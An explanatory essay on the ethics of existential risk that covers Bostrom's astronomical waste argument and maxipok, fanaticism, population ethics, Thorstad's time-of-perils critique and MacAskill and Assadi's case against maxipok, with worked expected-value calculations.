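Whether one counts future people also affects how existential risk compares with poverty, disease and other problems that people could spend money on. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed this in 1984, in a passage from *Reasons and Persons* that Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared three outcomes:

- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive
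- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so a war that kills everyone could also prevent almost all of human history. If those billion years were a single day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take up less than half a second.

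Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reports on a psychological test of the comparison and says gut feelings keep people from reflecting on the long term. That may explain some of the disagreement with Parfit, but a person could think carefully about the next billion years and still deny that the loss of unborn generations is as bad as he claims.

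### Counting the lives

Bostrom's 2013 paper puts numbers on what an existential catastrophe would destroy. It gives three estimates:

| Who could live | Main assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | A billion at a time, for a billion years | 10¹⁶ lives |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | One planet per 1,000 stars supports a billion people for a billion years | 10³⁴ years of life |
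| Human minds running on computers | Each star powers 10⁴² operations a second for 5 billion years, and one mind needs 10¹⁷ | 10⁵⁴ years of experience |

The first total, 10¹⁶, assumes that each person lives for about 100 years. The second implies that about 10¹⁹ stars are within reach. For the third, each star could run 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10²⁵ minds at once, and over 5 billion years those minds would have 5 × 10³⁴ years of experience. Multiplying by the number of stars gives roughly 10⁵⁴ years.

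These figures are lower bounds, as Bostrom calls them, only if the assumptions hold. Even the first requires humanity to last about a thousand times as long as a typical species. The third also requires that a computer can have experiences, and nobody knows whether one can. Bostrom replies that changing the less certain astronomical assumptions by a few powers of ten would still leave an enormous number.

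He then asks what a very small reduction in existential risk would be worth. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million. Using the lowest estimate:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

So the reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation. For a second calculation, Bostrom converts the largest estimate into 10⁵² lives of ordinary length and gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He also makes the reduction far smaller, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰:

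0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The paper gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low by its own assumptions. The error understates Bostrom's case, so it does not weaken his conclusion. But if an error that large makes no difference, the conclusion hardly depends on the details. It depends on accepting that the future could be vast and on being willing to multiply its value by any probability, however small.

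Both calculations also treat avoiding a catastrophe as if it secured the rest of the future, which depends on the risks in later centuries.

Bostrom also applies this reasoning to ordinary good deeds. By the lowest estimate, saving a billion lives is worth as much as a reduction in existential risk of one in ten million (10⁹ / 10¹⁶). He thinks that saving a billion people would almost certainly raise or lower the risk by more than that. Someone who accepts this could not tell whether saving them was good overall without estimating its effect on existential risk to within one part in ten million. Nobody can estimate it that precisely, which is a problem for an argument meant to help people choose between causes.

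### Maxipok

Bostrom had already turned the argument into a rule in 2002. The rule, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It is for people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

Maxipok has a similar name to maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, but following maxipok means trying to make extinction less likely. Nobody can remove existential risk completely. For example, a change in the structure of empty space might have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and be about to reach us at the speed of light. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever we do, so following maximin would mean choosing the action that would be best if extinction were near, which Bostrom concludes would require us all to start partying.

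Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value, because it ignores how good an OK outcome is. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the whole future 5 per cent worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected values are:

- without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
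- with it: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the government, but maximising expected value does not. The two rules agree only when the OK outcomes are about equally good, or when the available actions hardly affect which of them we get.

Bostrom presents maxipok as "at best" a rule of thumb for setting priorities, because people have other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He thinks altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that mainly make the giver feel good, and that existential risks are easy to neglect because they aren't hurting anyone yet. His advice in *Astronomical Waste* was less guarded, but it applied only to people who already accept standard utilitarianism. He told them to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

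### Tiny chances of vast rewards

Many people will feel that something has gone wrong when a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk outweighs a billion lives. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives a purer example. A donor can give $2,000 either to a malaria charity, which would certainly save one life with it, or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has, say, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research, and would still favour it if the number of happy lives were finite but large enough. Wilkinson's own intuition is that this cannot be right.

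One could avoid the result by ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or by capping how much any outcome can count. Both remedies have drawbacks. Suppose you can save one person for certain, and someone offers you a series of trades. Each trade lowers your chance of success by 1 per cent of its current value but multiplies the number of people you would save by ten. Each trade looks worth taking, but after 1,000 of them your chance of saving anyone is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

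*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) proves that every theory has an unpleasant implication in cases like this. A reckless theory implies that people should give up the sure thing for the final gamble. A timid theory sometimes permits them to turn down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is that every trade in the series is an improvement, yet the final gamble is no better than the sure thing. Wilkinson prefers recklessness, partly because people who reject it may have to let their choices depend on distant events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

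Bostrom admits in a note to his 2013 paper that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems, and Wilkinson lists him among the critics of fanaticism.

However, the case for reducing existential risk doesn't depend on such extreme gambles. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If a large public programme could lower that risk by one percentage point, it would have a one in 100 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and few people would ignore a chance of that size. The objection is more relevant to a single donor, whose effect on the risk may be very small.

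Even then, a threshold leads to strange conclusions. Suppose that everyone ignores probabilities below one in a billion, and that ten million donors could each lower the risk by one in ten billion. Each would conclude that giving was pointless, although together they would have lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is equivalent in expectation to saving eight million people alive today. So the objection is a good reason to distrust the 10⁻²⁰ calculation, but not to dismiss small contributions to a large effort.

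### People who will never exist

Nearly all the people counted in Bostrom's totals do not exist yet. If humanity dies out, they never will, and it is hard to say whom their absence harms. Owen Clifton, whose paper Queen's University summarises, states the common objection that we have reason "to make people happy, not to make happy people".

A total utilitarian replies that every additional happy life makes the world better, whoever lives it. But this view implies that a large enough population whose lives were barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives were excellent, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Clifton adds that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia by being bigger, so the view does not explain why losing a utopia seems so much worse.

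Many people hold something in between, known as the procreation asymmetry. On this view, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Some philosophers have concluded that extinction would then be desirable, since some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the others counts for nothing. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that this does not follow. Consider three possible worlds, where the numbers measure how well each person's life goes:

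| World | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is not worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because it has more wellbeing and shares it equally. So C cannot be worse than A. But C differs from A only in that the first person is worse off and there is an extra happy life. Adding a happy life is neutral under the asymmetry, yet here it must have cancelled out the harm to the first person. In the same way, many happy lives might cancel out a few miserable ones, so survival need not be worse than extinction.

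Added lives can also cancel out benefits. If the first person has 6 and the second has 1, the world is worse than one where both have 5, which is no better than A. So the world with 6 and 1 cannot be better than A, although the first person has gained. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore struggle to show that survival is better than extinction, even if they have some other reason to value it. They can still care about the people alive now, but they have no reason to count the absence of 10¹⁶ future lives as a loss.

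### Whether the date matters

Humanity will die out eventually, whatever we do. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when. People have good personal reasons to want successors, such as wanting to leave behind children or work that others will value, but these reasons can be outweighed if the successors would suffer badly.

One reply is that everyone also dies eventually, and we still think it matters whether someone dies at 20 or at 80. Mogensen draws a similar comparison, noting that we judge how bad a death is by how the person's life would have gone without it. But the extra 60 years are good for the person who lives them, whereas the extra centuries of human survival would mostly be lived by other people. If those people's existence doesn't make the world better, the comparison fails.

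*Unfinished Business* gives a different answer, developing the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's idea that early extinction would leave important business unfinished. This explains why the date of extinction could matter even if we don't add up anyone's happiness, but it also suggests that the date would matter less once people had finished the business. Mogensen considers an even less hopeful possibility for people who value excellence above comfort, which is that humanity could go on for too long if we judge it by its average level of achievement. Similarly, Francis Ford Coppola's career as a film-maker would arguably have been more impressive if he had retired in 1980, after his best films.

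As Bostrom describes Lenman's view, the date of human extinction is unimportant only if extinction does not come "too soon". So Lenman could still want to prevent extinction this century, but he rejects the idea that a billion further years make preventing it overwhelmingly important.

### More suffering than happiness

If the future contains more suffering than happiness, a larger future is worse, and Bostrom's multiplication becomes an argument for extinction. Mogensen notes that when Parfit returned to the subject in 2011, he wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

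Some evidence supports optimism about people. In one international survey, about 84 per cent described themselves as very or quite happy. But humans also affect animals, and the United States alone produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007. Many people believe that these birds have lives not worth living, though the researchers Norwood and Lusk disagree. Humans have also reduced the number of wild animals, which is good or bad depending on whether those animals' lives were worth living. This evidence doesn't settle what life will be like over the next thousand years or the next billion.

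How optimistic one has to be to prefer survival to extinction depends on how much weight one gives suffering. If a good future is worth 100, a bad one −100 and extinction 0, survival is better when a good future is more likely than a bad one. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the bad future is worth −1,000, and the chance of a good future has to be above 91 per cent.

Caution about risk can have a similar effect. Suppose that survival has equal chances of being worth 100 and −50, for an expected value of 25. The philosopher Lara Buchak allows a very cautious person to give the worse half of the outcomes five times as much weight as the better half:

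(5 × −50 + 1 × 100) / 6 = −25

For that person, extinction is better. Buchak argues that we should be very cautious on behalf of future people because we don't know what risks they would accept. Richard Pettigrew argues that such caution favours extinction. Mogensen objects that the reason for caution applies to the risks each person faces in their own life. It doesn't justify equal caution about total wellbeing, because no one person bears that risk.

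A defender of maxipok can also reply that a future full of suffering isn't an OK outcome. It would itself be an existential catastrophe, so the rule tells us to prevent it as well. This is right, but maxipok treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose that we have to choose between two plans:

- an 80 per cent chance of a good future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction: 0.80 × 100 + 0.20 × 0 = 80
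- an 81 per cent chance of a good future and a 19 per cent chance of lasting misery: 0.81 × 100 + 0.19 × (−100) = 62

Under maxipok, the second plan is better because it has a higher chance of an OK outcome. Anyone who thinks some futures are much worse than extinction should abandon the rule in cases like this.

### Reasons that don't depend on the totals

People who reject these totals can still have strong reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. Robert Adams sees the future of humanity as a shared project. He compares it to a single life, whose overall shape matters as well as the quality of each moment. A catastrophe would cut the project off, but the project doesn't become 10³⁶ times more important if it involves 10⁵² people instead of 10¹⁶. On Adams's view, preventing existential catastrophe is therefore a major aim, but it doesn't rank above all others. Creating a more just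 society is also part of the project.

Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and that we should not want to be the failing link in the chain. Like trustees, we would have to take reasonable care of the inheritance and not gamble with it, but we would not have to make it as large as possible or neglect everyone who needs help now.

Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual intellectual, emotional and ethical abilities, and that we should therefore want it to continue. His argument supports keeping humanity going, but not filling the universe with people. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves such protection without qualification. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Anyone who wants to preserve valuable things as they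 are also has to consider how many other species humans are driving to extinction.

The interests of people now alive are the least controversial ground, and it is possible to estimate how much priority they support. About eight billion people would die in a sudden extinction. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth:

- counting only people alive now: 80 lives
- counting everyone who could live on Earth: 100 million lives
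- counting 10⁵² minds on computers: 10⁴⁴ lives

Reducing the risk by one full percentage point would be worth 80 million present lives. In 2019 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that malaria nets prevented a child's death for about $3,710, a figure Wilkinson cites. At that price, saving 80 million lives would cost about $300 billion. So for someone who counts only present people, a programme that achieved the reduction would be a better use of money than nets if it cost $100 billion, but a worse one if it cost $1 trillion.

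Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in 2003. Assuming that extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life, he wrote that reducing existential risk is "very important but not completely dominating". He added that the stakes could be astronomical even for present people if they had as little as a 1 per cent chance of living to enjoy the resources of other stars. Stakes that large would restore much of the priority of reducing existential risk.

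## Whether the priority depends on a safe and all-or-nothing future

Preventing an existential catastrophe this century saves 10¹⁶ lives only if no later catastrophe prevents those lives. Bostrom's lowest estimate assumes that humanity lasts a billion years, which is ten million centuries. His case for putting existential risk first therefore depends on later centuries being far safer than this one. Maxipok also assumes that people can do little to improve the futures that avoid catastrophe.

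### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what happens to Bostrom's argument if the danger continues. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

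v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries (0.80/0.20) if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose that a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, and does nothing about later risks. Anyone who gets through this century has the century itself, worth v, and then the same prospects as before, worth 4v, which makes 5v. The future is therefore worth:

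- without the programme: 0.80 × 5v = 4v
- with the programme: 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v

The gain is 0.1v, the value of ten years of human life at the present scale. In general, surviving this century is worth v/r, and cutting the risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving by f × r, so the gain is f × r × v/r = fv. The risk cancels out because, when it is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more risk but saves a shorter expected future. Even removing this century's risk completely would gain only v, one century's worth of value.

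Thorstad tries several ways of making the model more generous. If the programme cut the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, it would still gain only five-ninths of v. Later centuries might also be worth more than this one because they have more people or better lives. The published version of the paper, *High risk, low reward* (2023), calculates what the original programme would gain at two levels of constant risk:

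| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| With the number of centuries | 0.5v | 50v |
| With the square of that number | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of that number | 60.5v | 75 million v |

Value might grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in all directions at a steady speed. Growth makes the programme more valuable in every case, but far more so when the risk is low, because people have to survive to reach the better centuries.

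If value grew exponentially, by at least 25 per cent per century, the sum would be infinite even at a risk of 20 per cent per century. Thorstad answers that nothing grows exponentially for ever. If average income grew by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

### If the danger passes

Now let the risk fall to 0.1 per cent per century as soon as this century is over. Surviving it is then worth v + 999v = 1,000v, and the same programme changes the value of the future as follows:

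- without the programme: 0.80 × 1,000v = 800v
- with the programme: 0.82 × 1,000v = 820v

The gain has risen from 0.1v to 20v, although the programme does what it did before. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

The dangerous period also has to be short. If the risk stays at 20 per cent for some time before falling to 0.1 per cent, the programme gains:

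- after two centuries of danger: 16v
- after five: 8.3v
- after ten: 2.8v
- after twenty: 0.4v
- after fifty: 0.1v

Thorstad's text gives 160v for two centuries, but his table shows that this is the figure for a later risk of 0.01 per cent. He compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has a 64 per cent chance of reaching Monday and good reason to spend money on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

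Applying the model to Bostrom's own example shows how safe the future has to be. His lowest estimate implies a billion lives per century, and he wanted to know what it would be worth to lower existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. If the dangerous period ends with this century, the answer depends on the later risk:

| Later risk per century | Centuries expected if humanity survives this one | Lives gained |
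|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| One in ten million | 10 million | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives therefore holds only if the later risk is about one in ten million per century. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the reduction is worth 50 lives, fewer than the 80 it would save among people now alive.

*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) announced Thorstad's result, but its title does not distinguish risk in this century from risk in later ones. If later centuries will be safe anyway, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 20v when that risk is 20 per cent and only 2v when it is 2 per cent. Pessimism about this century therefore makes the work more valuable, and only pessimism about later centuries makes it less valuable. The simple model does not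 separate the two because it uses one r for all centuries. Thorstad cites Ord's estimate of a one in six risk by 2100 as an example of pessimism, but that estimate does not imply the same risk in every later century.

The priority claim thus depends on a conditional technological optimism, the belief that if humanity survives the next few centuries, later technology will make it very safe, or at least will not endanger it. Someone can hold this belief and still expect humanity to die out by 2100. It is quite different from Andreessen's belief that technology turns out well by default.

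### Reasons to expect safety

In 2013 Bostrom gave three reasons why risk might be low after technological maturity. Self-sustaining settlements in space would survive a disaster confined to one planet. Fewer dangerous inventions would be left to discover. And a mature civilisation would be superintelligent, or have superintelligent advisers, so it could foresee dangers and plan for them.

Settlements clearly help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts all natural risks together at only about one in 10,000 per century, so removing them would hardly change his total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Engineered plagues could also travel on spacecraft. Settlements around distant stars would be safer,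 since a danger moving at less than the speed of light would take years to reach them. But Thorstad expects this protection to be many millennia away, and if the risk were 20 per cent per century, humanity would almost certainly have died out by then.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that nobody can be so sure about the pace of space travel. Suppose safety has a 10 per cent chance of coming after two centuries and a 90 per cent chance of taking fifty centuries. The programme then gains about 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.1v = 1.7v, nearly all of it from the less likely case. So an estimate based on the most likely date can badly understate the value of surviving until then. But the objection doesn't show that early settlements would provide the needed protection. Settlements on Mars would come sooner than settlements around other stars, but they would offer much less safety from the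 dangers that worry Bostrom most.

Thorstad has a general argument against the idea that dangerous inventions will run out. People think existential risk is high now because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful still. Bostrom can reply that the number of possible inventions may be limited, so a civilisation that has made nearly all of them faces few surprises. But old inventions can stay dangerous. People still have to avoid using nuclear weapons every year, decades after inventing them in the 1940s. Even if new dangers run out, humanity will be safe only if it also finds lasting defences against the existing ones.

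Superintelligent foresight is the most important of the three reasons because it could work quickly and against many dangers at once. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote, saying that its questions are too difficult for one paper. According to Chappell, Thorstad elsewhere calls the idea "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", which is not an argument against it. A better reason for doubt is that if several rival powers had superintelligent advisers, the advisers could help with attack as well as defence. Bostrom answers that a civilisation that reached maturity in the right way might already have solved its global coordination problems. That may be so, but the low risk would then come from a political achievement as much as from intelligence.

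Other writers expect people to become wiser or richer, and so more careful. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad argues that a country with 5 per cent of the world's people receives about 5 per cent of the benefit when it reduces a global risk, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to act, which he considers far too little. But a stronger reason to act does not translate directly into a lower risk, and unity could also end arms races, which are themselves dangerous. Thorstad's better objection is that Ord does not explain why humanity would become united, or how soon.

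The economic argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose model has existential risk rise with consumption, C, and fall with the output of safety measures, H:

risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

The other letters are constants. If ε and β are both 1, and people double their consumption while producing eight times as much safety, the risk falls to a quarter of its original level. Rich people gain little from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should move workers and researchers into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under certain conditions the best allocation drives risk towards zero, though the risk may rise first.

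Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two doubts. First, the risks that most worry pessimists, from AI and engineered plagues, come from technology more than from consumption, and safety research can add to them. Learning to deflect asteroids, for example, would also let someone steer one towards the Earth. Second, societies seldom allocate resources in the best way. Each country would rather leave global safety to the others, and politicians rarely plan beyond the next election. The model therefore shows that rich societies could spend enough on safety to escape the danger, but gives little reason to think they will.

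### Whether a small chance is enough

Even a doubtful hypothesis can matter a great deal if the stakes are high enough. Chappell argues that a 1 per cent chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true would suffice. If the later risk were one in ten million, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent would gain 0.02 × 10,000,000v = 200,000v. One per cent of that is 2,000v, so the value of the cut if the hypothesis is false hardly affects the total. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues similarly from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives. A one in 10,000 chance that the figure is right still leaves 10⁴⁸ lives in expectation.

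Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, answers that people need evidence to justify the 1 per cent. Anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time. Most such scenarios must have tiny probabilities, since they exclude one another. The version of the time of perils that produces the largest numbers combines several strong claims: risk is very high now, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for perhaps a billion years without exception. Thorstad does not find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of even 10⁻¹⁵.

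Chappell replies in the comments that Thorstad is treating his own starting assumptions as the default and asking everyone else to refute them. Chappell finds it plausible that humanity would be stable if it survived the next few centuries, and cites an argument for this by the researcher Carl Shulman.

Thorstad is right that the 1 per cent figure cannot be assumed without argument. But in the example, the possibility of safety adds less than the 0.1v that the programme gains anyway only if its probability is below about one in two million. To assign a probability that low, someone would have to be nearly certain that AI, better defences and distant settlements will all fail to make people safe. Nobody has comparable reasons for expecting Carol. The argument also does not depend on risk being high now, since lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth just as much if the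 risk is 2 per cent as if it is 20 per cent.

Thorstad's stronger point is that nobody can make this move indefinitely. If the case requires that the future is safe, that it is huge and that the right theory of choice supports pursuing small probabilities, and each has a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance is one in a million. Large stakes can outweigh one or two such reductions, but each makes the case more like the gambles that many people reject as fanatical.

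The debate has remained fairly informal. *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a forum question, asks whether leading longtermists or their organisations have ever officially replied to Thorstad. The poster knew only of discussion in comments.

### Futures in between

A superintelligent system that could keep humanity safe for a billion years could also preserve whatever values and institutions it started with. The kind of future people had secured would then matter much more, but maxipok doesn't take this into account as long as they avoid catastrophe. Beckstead (2013) had already argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that the size of the future gives people reason to improve it in any way they can, not only by reducing existential risk. The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop the objection in *Beyond Existential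 Risk* (January 2026).

They split the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ gains:

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better. For the strong world government that prevents bioterrorism, the sum is 0.01 × 100 − 1 × 5 = −4. Maxipok counts only the first part.

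Ignoring the second part would do little harm if nearly all futures were either excellent or nearly worthless, and no action could change that. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. Bostrom had made a similar point in a reply to Beckstead, saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for the premise and reject them all.

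One argument is that every reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is best and do it, much as a planet's gravity captures anything that comes close enough. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Very rich people might run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on moral aims, but those aims could be mistaken, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

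Another argument is that value has an upper limit that is easy to get close to. A hundred billion free and happy people on an unspoilt Earth may seem nearly as good as a future could be, and few of us would risk that world for a one in a thousand chance of something even better. But suffering does not seem to have a similar limit, since doubling the number of people in agony always makes things much worse. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. If the best future is worth about as much as one good planet, while the worst fills every system with misery, a chance of the worst above roughly one in 10²² would make human survival bad in expectation, so this argument does not support maxipok. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the authors' forum summary of their paper, doubts that vast numbers of people would go on living such lives if they could end them. That doubt is reasonable for people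 who control their own lives, but not for animals or prisoners.

The last argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than most others, so any future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. On the other hand, sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the stimulus that causes them, and pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, and confidence would be odd given how little anyone knows about the experiences of beings very different from us.

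Even if the best use of resources is far better than any other, different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that make the best use of resources hold 30 per cent of the stars, the future is worth roughly 30 per cent of the maximum. Such a division could last, because the distances between stars may make each system easy to defend. But the same commenter points out that dividing space among a vast number of groups could make surviving until the division the main priority. If each of 1,000 groups had an independent 30 per cent chance of acting well, nearly every surviving future would be worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. The groups would probably not be independent, though, since they would all inherit ideas and AI systems from the same few societies on Earth. Improving those ideas early could make all the groups better at once.

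A defender of maxipok could also say that smaller improvements fade over time, so only catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi answer that values or institutions may become permanent this century, which they think is at least as likely as extinction. AI systems can make exact copies of themselves and check the copies against the original, so a system that enforces a constitution could in principle do so forever. A dictator might seize power for ten years, use those years to secure another twenty, and acquire such a system in that time. The commenter doubts that even an AI's values would stay fixed, because new evidence can change what its concepts mean. If an AI's values can change in this way, permanent tyranny is less likely, and existential risk is lower than people who worry about it suppose.

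### Whether a mediocre future is a catastrophe

Suppose that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 0, an 80 per cent chance of one worth 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 1. The expected value is 0.80 × 0.3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.34. Consider two plans:

- halve the chance of 0 and spread the five points over the other futures in proportion: 0.844 × 0.3 + 0.106 × 1 ≈ 0.359, a gain of 0.019
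- move five points from 0.3 to 1: 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.375, a gain of 0.035

Improving a mediocre future is worth nearly twice as much here, but this result depends on how likely a mediocre future is. If its chance is 5 per cent and the chance of an excellent future is 85 per cent, halving the chance of a future worth 0 gains 0.048, while raising the value of every mediocre future to 1 gains only 0.035. The comparison also assumes that both plans are equally easy. If the same effort could move only two percentage points of probability from 0.3 to 1, it would gain 0.014, and halving the chance of a future worth 0 would be better even in the original case.

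A defender of maxipok can say that a future stuck at 0.3 is itself a flawed realization, the kind of existential catastrophe in which humanity reaches maturity but realises only a small part of the possible value. Moving people out of it would then be a way of reducing existential risk. The table shows how this changes what maxipok recommends, and adds a plan that turns all the worthless futures into mediocre ones:

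| Plan | Gain in expected value | Added chance of an OK outcome if 0.3 is OK | Added chance if 0.3 is a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of 0 | 0.019 | 5 points | 0.6 points |
| Move five points from 0.3 to 1 | 0.035 | none | 5 points |
| Move ten points from 0 to 0.3 | 0.030 | 10 points | none |

If a future worth 0.3 counts as a catastrophe, the best of the three plans ranks first under maxipok. But turning a worthless future into one worth 0.3 then counts as no improvement, and the plan that does this ranks last although it is nearly as good as the best. The existential risk in this example also becomes 90 per cent. Maxipok can be defended in this way only by changing it into a different rule, which is to maximise the chance of an excellent future.

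Nor is it clear that the definition allows this. Thirty per cent of something is not a small part of it in ordinary English, though Bostrom also wrote that humanity should aim to put most of the resources within reach to "near-optimal use", which suggests a stricter standard. By Greaves's definition, getting stuck at 0.3 is not a catastrophe in this example, because it lowers expected value by only 12 per cent, from 0.34. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most ways humanity could get permanently stuck short of the best future would leave less than a tenth of the value. Such outcomes would count as catastrophes on almost any reading. If the proposal is true, maxipok is usually good advice, but it is no help in assessing a future worth 0.3.

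The same commenter grants that Bostrom sometimes wrote in support of a strong version of maxipok, but is not sure he would have accepted the version that MacAskill and Assadi attack. MacAskill and Assadi test whether the best actions are always close to the best at reducing existential risk. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. This is a fair defence of his 2013 paper, but it does not support treating existential risk as the only thing that matters for the long term.

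MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern advanced AI, and widespread moral reflection before anything becomes permanent. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a companion series by MacAskill, adds proposals on the rights of AI systems. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes how some longtermists have already shifted their focus over the past few years towards dangers such as extreme concentrations of power, though its author still sees a clear reason to focus on extinction.

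Maxipok may be easier for people to agree on than these alternatives. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* notes that the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should last. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this difficulty because they only postpone the choice. Governments could ban claims on space resources for a fixed period, or write treaties that lapse unless each generation renews them, without first agreeing on what the best future would be.

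## How existential risks are estimated and ranked

To use maxipok or any of its rivals, people need some idea of how likely each danger is and how much they can do about it. No existential catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of one by counting past cases, as insurers do with house fires.

### Why the past is a poor guide

In 2002, Bostrom described two ways to estimate existential risk. The direct way is to list everything that could go wrong and give each item a probability. The indirect way is to look for general facts about the world that constrain the total risk, so that the estimate relies less on guesses about future machines.

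Humans have lived with asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases for hundreds of thousands of years, which suggests that these are unlikely to kill us all in the next hundred. Bostrom relied on this argument in 2013, but only for natural risks. It doesn't apply to engineered viruses or machine intelligence, because humans have never had to survive them.

Even for natural risks, the argument is weaker than it looks because of what philosophers call an observation selection effect. Suppose life lasts long enough to produce intelligent beings on half of all Earth-like planets, or on only one in a million. Either way, all intelligent beings will find an unbroken record of survival in their past, so they can't infer from the record which is true. Bostrom made this point in 2002, and it is in tension with his later argument. But other evidence does not depend on our own survival. Craters on the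 Moon show how often large rocks hit this part of the solar system, and fossils show how long other species lasted.

The effect also hides only disasters that would have left nobody to notice them. Survivors would have recorded a nuclear war that killed half of humanity, so the absence of one since 1945 is some evidence that such wars are not very likely in any given year, though eight decades is a short record.

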